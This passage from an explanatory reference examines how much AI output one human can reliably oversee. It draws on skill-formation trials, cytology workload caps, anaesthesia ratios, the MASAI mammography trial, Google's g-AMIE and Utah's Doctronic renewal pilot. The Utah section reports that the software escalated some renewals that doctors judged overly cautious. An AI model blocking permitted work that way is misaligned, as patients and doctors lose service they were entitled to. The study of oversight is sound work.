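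Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports another randomised experiment in which using AI did not harm people's work after they lost access to it.

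The studies disagree partly because people asked the AI to do different things. Most of Contractor and Reyes' students had it explain things. About one in eleven of the AI users had it do the work for them. These students handed in better essays on the day, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a set of trials with 1,222 participants that showed the same pattern, with the harm concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

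Time probably matters too. Students in Contractor and Reyes' study had the same 35 minutes with or without AI, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and looking things up. In a firm, the time AI saves usually goes into more output. A manager who raises the oversight ratio takes away time a junior might have used to read the case behind the draft.

All of these trials were short, and most participants were students or people learning something new. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

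### Patent lawyers after three months

In the trial that comes closest to professional review, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to work with or without an AI drafting tool for three months. Lawyers with the tool wrote drafts that were 0.34 standard deviations better after ten days and 0.38 better after ninety, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. At the end, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent application without AI.

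Lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better on this unaided review if they had spent the three months using the tool. The gain was 0.45 standard deviations, according to a 2026 summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, so the average senior lawyer who had used the tool outscored about two thirds of those who had not. Lawyers who already know what a sound application looks like may get better at checking by correcting AI drafts every day. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but their scores spread out, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes more strong scores and more low ones.

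The evidence on juniors is weak because only 24 of them did the unaided review, and seven of those had worked without the tool. With groups that small, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. Nearly a third of the lawyers dropped out before the end. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and the firms did patent work for Google.

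Even so, the trial is evidence against the idea that experienced professionals quickly lose their judgement by working with AI. It is weaker evidence about supervising many systems at once, because each lawyer used one tool on their own drafts.

A trial with law students suggests that the stage at which people use AI can matter. Four professors at the University of Minnesota had about 100 students use AI either from the outset or only to edit a finished draft, according to Midwest Frontier AI. One of the professors, Daniel Schwarcz, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that those who used it early did better later, even after they lost access to it. Both groups used AI, so the trial cannot show whether students would have learned more without it.

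### Where future reviewers come from

Law firms have traditionally trained reviewers through work that clients paid for. Cline (2026) describes the usual method, in which a junior drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily, and the junior revises it. This training added little to the firm's costs. If a system now writes the memorandum, the firm has to pay for the training separately or go without it.

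Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgement before AI existed, and may not outlast those experts. Early employment figures are consistent with this worry. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the American jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Many of those jobs are outside the licensed professions, and the lab does not consider the effect of AI on employment settled.

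A firm needs fewer juniors to replace its reviewers than it used to employ. If a firm has 20 reviewers who each stay in the role for 25 years, it must replace 0.8 a year. If half of all trainees leave before they qualify, it must hire 1.6 a year, and with seven years of training it will have at most 11 trainees at any time. A firm that doubles its oversight ratio and so needs only ten reviewers needs half as many trainees. But each firm can also avoid the whole cost of training by hiring reviewers trained elsewhere, which works only as long as someone else is training them.

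Some firms may bet that in seven years the software won't need human checking. AI is improving so fast that they could be right about many tasks. But a firm that is wrong can't make up those seven years, and it will still need someone with a licence to sign.

Managers may not notice that juniors are failing to learn, because the juniors' AI-assisted work looks good. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help consistently overstated how well they did afterwards without it. The juniors may not notice either. Autor warns young professionals of an "illusion of competence" in Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026).

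### What the remedies cost

Firms could try to preserve reviewers' skill by having them do some work without AI, rotating them out of reviewing, testing them, or keeping some work for juniors to do by hand. Each of these leaves less time for checking. The table uses invented amounts of time to show the effect on the reviewer who has 360 minutes a day and can cover 1.8 systems.

| Remedy | Amount | Share of reviewing time | Systems covered |
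|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted practice | One working day in 20 | 5% | 1.71 |
| Rotation | One reviewer in five does the work by hand at any time | 20% | 1.44 per person |
| Testing | Three hours every three months | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Correcting juniors' own drafts | Four drafts a week, 45 minutes each | 10% | 1.62 |

A small benefit is enough to justify the remedies that take less reviewing time. If a firm gives up 5% of that time for practice and runs fewer systems as a result, it releases fewer errors in total as long as its catch rate stays at 80%. The total would return to its earlier level only if the catch rate fell to about 79%. Practice is therefore worthwhile if it prevents a fall of more than about one percentage point. Rotation takes 20% of reviewing time, so it has to prevent a fall of five points.

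It is unclear whether practice without AI prevents a decline in skill. The Polish endoscopists kept doing plenty of colonoscopies without AI, but their detection in those examinations still dropped. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI completely for a while and ended up about where they had started. Firms might therefore do better with a week of work by hand every few months than with an occasional hour, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two studies, which differ in many ways.

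There is even less evidence for rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed only as a way to keep people attentive. One practical advantage of rotation is that a reviewer doing the work by hand also produces something the firm can sell.

Testing is the least expensive remedy and the only one that shows whether a firm has a problem, but it will miss small problems. If a three-hour test contains 36 outputs, 18 of them wrong, a reviewer's measured catch rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 250 wrong outputs, so a firm has to pool results from several reviewers or several years. A reviewer who scores well may also catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work, where they are rarer.

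Competitive programming offers some evidence that tests without AI identify people with real skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had reached selective contests that ban AI, probably because the qualifying rounds let through people who had used AI to learn and kept out those who had used it to avoid learning. The finding is observational and concerns selection, so a firm could use such tests to identify juniors who are ready to review, but not to train the others.

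The randomised trials give the most support to keeping some work for juniors, but they don't support banning AI. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned well when they asked the AI questions and wrote the code themselves. In a 2025 trial that *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites, unrestricted AI left school pupils worse at mathematics once it was removed, while a version designed to support their learning avoided most of the harm. A junior could draft a memorandum, asking an AI system about the law while writing, and then defend the draft to a senior lawyer who marks it up. The senior lawyer's 45 minutes are the expensive part, and a firm that has raised its oversight ratio to the limit no longer has that time available.

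## Supervision ratios and workload limits in hospitals and laboratories

American regulators began limiting how much work one person in medicine may check or supervise long before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured what happens to patients as the load rises. The best evidence comes from cervical smear screening, anaesthesia supervision and mammogram reading. Software already helps examine smears and mammograms.

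### The daily cap on cervical smears

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a trained screener (a cytotechnologist) searches a slide of cells for signs of cancer or of changes that could lead to it. The screener can report normal slides independently and passes suspicious ones to a pathologist. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed "Pap mills", laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Under a 1988 federal law, a screener may examine at most 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces this limit to the Journal's article.

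That is 4.8 minutes a slide, and the limit shrinks with the hours a person spends screening:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone with six hours for checking, like the reviewer in the running example, could screen 75 slides. One inspector told Paxton that a laboratory that reads only one slide a year could in theory break the rule by reading it in four minutes.

*Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes the number 100 to expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing. She still thought workload limits had done more for quality than the tests screeners have to take.

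The cap is meant to be a maximum, within which the pathologist in charge must set a personal limit for each screener, based on accuracy, and review it every six months. The inspector estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners were given the maximum. If a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to screen all of that day's slides again, but the inspector had never seen a laboratory notice a breach on its own. Staff checked that the daily total was below 100 but did not divide it by the hours worked.

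States can set lower limits. California's was 80 when Paxton wrote. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) also sets 80 for cervical slides, though proposed revisions from August 2026 appear to raise the limit to 100.

### How to count a slide that a machine has screened

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas (fields of view) for the screener to examine. The screener can report the slide as negative if all of them look normal, but has to search the whole slide by hand if any looks abnormal. A competing device, approved in 2008, picks out ten areas. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) gives the first limits as 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for its competitor.

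The manufacturers' instructions gave these totals without explaining how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. Some laboratories counted it as one slide out of 200, although the screener had looked at the selected areas and then at everything else. Federal inspectors found laboratories counting in different ways, and in 2010 the FDA settled on a formula. Gutierrez gives the minutes that each type of review implies:

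| Type of review | Counts as | Implied time |
|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener's daily total may not exceed 100. If one slide in five needs a full search, the average slide counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, so a screener can handle 142 slides a day. A screener can reach 200 only if no slide needs a full search.

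The weights are still averages. After government researchers timed 102 screeners, Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal weights, which the imaging system would update using that person's work from the previous two to four weeks.

### Speed and missed disease

The limit of 200 slides a day rested on trials in which nobody screened that many. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, notes that the fastest screener's average of 230 slides was scaled up to eight hours from days with little more than four hours of screening, with no allowance for breaks or fatigue. The trials also left out most of the computer work. A screener who reads 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the computer take 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds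 per area.

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested the effects of faster screening. Three screeners used the ThinPrep system for eight weeks, with no other duties. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, and toward a target about 15% higher still for the last two. Other staff rescreened every slide.

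| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Time per slide | 5.0 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Slides searched in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The screeners saved time partly by searching fewer slides in full. They admitted afterwards to ignoring subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full search. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They treated the target as a quota, although the researchers had told them it was not one, and they did not think they could keep up the pace.

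The evidence for more missed disease is weaker than it appears in the table. The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, could be due to chance. Elsheikh and colleagues made it statistically significant by tripling both numbers, on the grounds that a second screener finds only about 30% of misses, but multiplying the counts adds no evidence. Their figures for abnormal slides at the fastest pace are also inconsistent. One total is 300 out of 3,107 (9.7%), but the individual screeners' results add up to 267 (8.6%). The fall from 10.4% is unlikely to be due to chance if the correct total is 267, but easily could be if it is 300.

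A second study, which Elsheikh summarises, used the same design with the competing device. Three other screeners went from 77 to 114 slides a day, and the share they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The two laboratories saw the same pattern, but the studies covered only six screeners in total.

These workloads were legal. Screeners in the first study examined 118 slides a day, which count as about 83 under the 2010 formula. They spent 6.7 hours a day on them, and the limit for that time is 84. At their usual pace, they screened the equivalent of 66 a day.

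That is close to what the profession now recommends. In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, advised that a laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method. It also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day, compulsory breaks, and a full search of at least 15% of machine-screened slides. The 15% minimum keeps screeners from skipping full searches altogether, which would be the easiest way to go faster.

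Most laboratories may not have needed the advice on workload limits. Birdsong (2012) cites a survey in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported rates below 50 to 69 slides a day. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. This threefold range for similar work suggests that the limits reflect how many missed cases and how much expense each country accepts, as well as how many slides a person can examine.

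### The same limit for an AI system

A newer device, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, uses AI to choose images of the most suspicious cells and show them on a screen. The FDA counts each review with it as half a slide, so a screener may again do up to 200 reviews a day.

In the manufacturer's trial, teams of a screener and a pathologist called 8.3% of abnormal cases normal when they used the AI, compared with 9.9% when they used a microscope. That difference could be due to chance, but with the AI the teams clearly recognised more of the serious lesions. They also raised more false alarms.

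The evidence on speed has some of the old weaknesses. The 12 screeners did not work on the trial full time. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, which seems to fit the 144 seconds that a limit of 200 allows, but a median does not reflect how long the slow cases took. One screener, with a median of 104 seconds, spent more than ten minutes on one case in 20. Slower screeners were no more accurate than faster ones, but a comparison between different people cannot show what happens when one person is hurried. In addition, between 31% and 39% of the cases were abnormal, several times the share in Elsheikh and colleagues' laboratory, and people miss more when targets are rare.

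### How many operations one anaesthesiologist can direct

Unlike a screener, who can examine slides one at a time, an anaesthesiologist may be responsible for several unconscious patients at once. In many American hospitals, a nurse anaesthetist or another trained person stays with each patient while the anaesthesiologist moves between operating rooms. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, pays for this "medical direction" of up to four operations at a time. The anaesthesiologist must examine each patient beforehand, plan the anaesthetic, take part in its most demanding stages, check on the patient often and remain available for emergencies. The limit of four is a condition of payment rather than a ban, and Medicare pays less for looser supervision of more than four operations.

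In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), Burns and colleagues tested whether the number of operations an anaesthesiologist covers, within that limit, is associated with patient deaths and complications. They studied major inpatient operations, excluding heart surgery, between 2010 and 2017. The analysis covered 578,815 adults at 23 hospitals (Mathias, 2022, *Anesthesiologist staffing ratio tied to mortality, morbidity*). For each patient, the researchers averaged the number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering during the surgery. If the anaesthesiologist covered two operations for the first half and four for the second, the average was three.

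The outcome was death within 30 days or a major complication, such as heart or breathing problems, bleeding or infection. After adjustment, it affected 5.06% of patients whose anaesthesiologist covered between one and two operations, 5.25% in the two-to-three group and 5.75% in the three-to-four group. The rate in the top group was about 14% higher than in the one-to-two group, or seven more patients harmed per 1,000. Most of the increase was between the top two groups. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*, the odds of harm were 10% higher in the top group than in the group just below it, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 16%.

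Nobody assigned the workloads at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Burns and colleagues matched patients on recorded characteristics, but hospitals that stretch their anaesthesiologists may also be short of nurses or intensive-care beds, which would make a heavy load look more dangerous than it is. A heavy load could also look safer than it is if anaesthesiologists take on fewer cases when one patient is very ill. The study left out operations in which trainee doctors did a quarter or more of the anaesthetic work, so it provides little evidence about supervising trainees. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others need to replicate the finding.

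The study concerns the supervision of people, so neither the limit of four nor the 14% can be applied to AI systems. A nurse anaesthetist watches the patient continuously, usually knows when something is wrong, and can start treatment while calling for help, but an AI system may make a mistake without any sign.

A professional who supervises AI agents that act in real time can be needed by two agents at once, just as an anaesthesiologist can be needed in two operations at once. Suppose that each operation needs the anaesthesiologist 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. When one patient needs help, the chance that another does too is 10% with two operations and 27% with four. An anaesthesiologist with four operations would face these conflicts even though the work fills at most 40% of the day. AI agents may not be able to keep things safe while they wait for help.

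### Fewer readings per woman in breast screening

Sweden, like several other European countries, normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which women need the second reading. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

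Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). With double reading, 1,000 women need 2,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves 1,120, enough to read every mammogram once and about 120 of them twice. If each radiologist does as many readings a day as before, the same staff can screen almost 80% more women. Hours probably fell by less than 44%, because the remaining readings included a larger share of suspicious mammograms, which take longer to read.

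The higher detection rate in the AI group could not by itself show that the method was safe, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the women with only one reading might have had others that went unnoticed. The researchers therefore waited to count *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the result with their colleagues:

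| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 74% | 80% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that interval cancers were not appreciably more common with AI, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by presenting it as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. There were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the true difference could be anything from about 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. There is stronger evidence that AI raised the share of cancers found at screening, for which epocrates, a medical reference service, reports a p-value of 0.031.

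The MASAI trial cannot show which part of the method helped, because the software both selected who got a second reading and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and no group in the trial had only one of these functions. All the women were screened in one country with one AI product.

Other programmes have had similar results outside a randomised trial. In the Capital Region of Denmark, Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared screening before and after the region introduced AI to select low-risk mammograms for a single reading. Readings fell by about a third, and radiologists found cancer in 0.82% of women, up from 0.70%. In a German study of about 463,000 women by Eisemann and colleagues (2025), radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But every mammogram in the German study still had two readers, so the study supports using AI to help find cancer,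 but not to reduce the number of readings. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI. Both results concern cancers found at screening, so they cannot replace MASAI's count of the cancers that screening missed.

### What each limit counts

| | Smear screening | Anaesthesia | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Slides per person per day, weighted by type of review | Operations directed at the same time | Human readings per woman |
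| Figure | 100 | 4 | 2 normally, about 1.1 with AI |
| Main risk it addresses | Rushed checks | Two patients needing help at once | Too few readings of risky cases |
| What it leaves open | How many errors the screener catches | How many operations a day, and how difficult they are | How many readings each radiologist does in a day |

For finished documents, such as contracts or reconciled accounts, a daily cap like the one for smears fits best, because the reviewer can check them one at a time. A firm that adopts such a cap should weight each output by measured checking time, including the time to open the file and record the decision. It should also watch for the shortcut the smear screeners took. If a lawyer may skim an AI summary or read the whole contract, a higher target will probably lead to more skimming. Requiring a minimum share of full readings would make that harder.

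A limit on simultaneous cases suits systems that act while the professional is supervising them and may need an immediate response. It is of little use for work that can wait in a queue, because a lawyer with ten finished memos to review is no more likely to face an emergency than a lawyer with one.

The MASAI method helps only where a firm checks some outputs more than once. If two people check every output, the reviewer in the running example, who can make 72 checks a day, accounts for 36 outputs, or 0.9 systems. If AI could safely reduce the average to 1.12 checks per output, as in the trial, the same reviewer would account for 64 outputs, or 1.6 systems. But most firms that use AI to draft have at most one person check each output, so they cannot save time this way. Removing that check would leave nobody reviewing the work, whereas in MASAI at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

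## Doctors who approve decisions made by software

In the MASAI trial, software decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram, but a radiologist still judged every image. In other arrangements the software makes more of the decision, drafting a treatment plan, renewing a prescription or rejecting an insurance claim, and a doctor approves the result. The doctor may read the whole case first or just click to approve, which takes about a second, and the record shows a doctor's name either way.

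### Google's g-AMIE study

American doctors have long supervised nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients but have less training than a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models the oversight of g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat, on this arrangement. One part of the system asks about symptoms and medical history until it can list the likely diagnoses, then asks further questions to tell them apart. A second part checks each reply and removes any personal medical advice. A third writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

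A doctor later reviews the transcript, the note and the message on a screen. The doctor can edit the note and the message, approve the message, or arrange to speak to the patient directly. This is review before release, but the doctor doesn't have to be present during the interview, so one doctor could supervise many interviews at once.

The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. They compared it with two groups of people who did the same job under the same ban on giving advice. One group consisted of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other of primary care doctors with less than five years' independent experience. Primary care doctors with at least five years' experience reviewed the work of all three. Independent doctors then judged that g-AMIE took better histories and wrote better summaries, diagnoses and plans than either group.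 The final decisions after review were also better when g-AMIE had done the interview, and the reviewing doctors preferred working with it.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took less time than a doctor's full consultation, although the consultation times come from earlier studies. The saving also depends on how often the reviewer decides to speak to the patient. Suppose a consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes ten. A doctor with six hours could then handle 36 patients instead of 18. If one review in four leads to a full consultation, the number falls to 24.

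Reviewing may also be more tiring per minute than consulting. A doctor who interviews a patient learns about the case gradually, while a reviewer has to take in a transcript, a long note and a letter at once, and notice what is missing. One note from the study did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A reviewer can easily miss an omission like that because nothing on the screen is wrong.

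Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce normal practice and probably underestimates the human clinicians, since doctors seldom have to take a history without hinting at a diagnosis. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the junior doctors on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to such constraints and had more years of practice. The better final decisions also aren't a measure of how well the reviewers caught errors, since a good draft leads to a good decision even if the reviewer adds nothing. And 60 scenarios are too few to find rare mistakes. By the rule of three, a system that made no dangerous error in 60 cases could still make one in every 20 cases.

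### Utah's plan for withdrawing the doctor

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval of each one. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office did this for Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The agreement dates from October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

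A patient proves their identity, photographs a pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software also checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The software can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. If the records conflict or the case looks complicated, it sends the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

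The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus an analysis of escalated cases every quarter |

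Other accounts give different thresholds, partly because the state changed them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. This is a lower threshold than 250 patients, because many patients renew more than one drug. Under the revised terms, each group of medications has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office still has to approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves phase one.

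The agreement requires a review of every case in phase two and leaves sampling to phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, so it probably merges the two phases. A 10% check of 1,000 patients would leave about 900 with a prescription that no doctor had looked at.

### What a clean record would establish

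If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate under the rule of three would be 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%. Up to 12 of the next 1,000 patients could then receive a wrong renewal before a doctor saw it. After 1,250 checks with no errors, the bound falls to 0.24%, or 240 wrong renewals in every 100,000. If the doctors recognise only 80% of wrong decisions, the bounds rise to 1.5% and 0.3%.

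Those 1,250 checks may also cover several versions of the software, because Doctronic's plan includes regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes.

The rule of three is a good reason to count each medication group separately. If 2,250 prescriptions contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for the whole mixture would be 0.13%. But if most of them were for blood pressure pills, they would provide little evidence about blood thinners, for which a mistake can be far more serious. With 250 error-free checks in each group, the bound is 1.2% for each.

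Phase three gives much weaker evidence each month. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month, doctors would check 50 to 100 of them. A month without errors would show only that the error rate was below 6% with 50 checks, or below 3% with 100. These checks might be enough to detect a sudden breakdown, but not a rise from one error in 1,000 to one in 100.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Either the first or the second doctor considered 97% of all the recommended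 renewals appropriate. Doctors also judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, the results work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Software recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Software recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Software escalated, doctor agreed | 193 |
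| Software escalated, doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because only the recommendations that the first doctor rejected went to a second doctor. A second doctor would probably have rejected some of the 655 that the first had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, goes further and says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. To establish that, second doctors would have to review a random sample of all the cases without knowing what the first doctor or the software had decided.

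Neither percentage measures how many of the software's mistakes the doctors caught. The doctors worked for Doctronic, saw what the software recommended, and judged each case on the information it had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent fall, the doctor might not have known to ask either. A doctor who approved everything without reading it would have an agreement rate of 100%. But a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have harmed anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. It also mentions an outside test in which people tried to mislead the software and found weaknesses.

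The escalations have a large effect on how many requests one doctor can cover. Suppose that checking a renewal takes three minutes and an escalated case takes 15, as in this reference's opening example, and that the doctor has six hours a day:

| Arrangement | Share of requests escalated | Requests one doctor can cover per day |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor checks every renewal | 28% | 57 |
| Doctor checks 10% of renewals | 28% | 82 |
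| Doctor checks 10% of renewals, and the overly cautious escalations stop | 19% | 115 |

If doctors stop reviewing 90% of renewals, their capacity rises by less than half, because escalated cases take up most of the day. Cutting unnecessary escalations then adds more capacity than the move to sampling did, so a company that wants to save doctors' time has a strong reason to make its software less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state wrote that it was in no hurry for that to happen. A doctor probably won't read a renewal that is no longer escalated, so the state would need to check those cases separately to find out whether the caution was unnecessary.

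### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient. The doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. Without that reassessment, patients who keep renewing can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

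The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the software asks about side effects and interactions. It invited the board to review the data and future proposals. The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but the board's argument applies mostly to the later phases, in which the patient receives the drug before a doctor reviews the case, or without any doctor's review.

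Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded part of the board's case in a memorandum. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but not their kidney function, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. The office accepted that this information matters most for the long-term conditions the pilot covers, but argued that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little review of each, and pharmacists in most states can issue an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone.

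The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical records or take a free video appointment, but let them decline both. A strict requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding screening questions before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Any sign of bleeding would send the request to a doctor. The memorandum is not entirely consistent about the risk. It argues that records matter less because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests, but it also calls for current laboratory values before the software renews the three clot-preventing drugs.

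The memorandum also addressed who pays if a renewal harms someone. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the health-law scholar Michelle Mello had already criticised such disclaimers in a medical journal. She also objected to the thin evidence before launch and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The main study in Doctronic's proposal compared its AI with doctors on 500 urgent-care visits, a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug still suits a patient. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

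### After the October 2026 expansion

Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026, for prescription renewals, care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the software makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. The state limits it to adults with milder acne and to creams and gels. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually run without human review.

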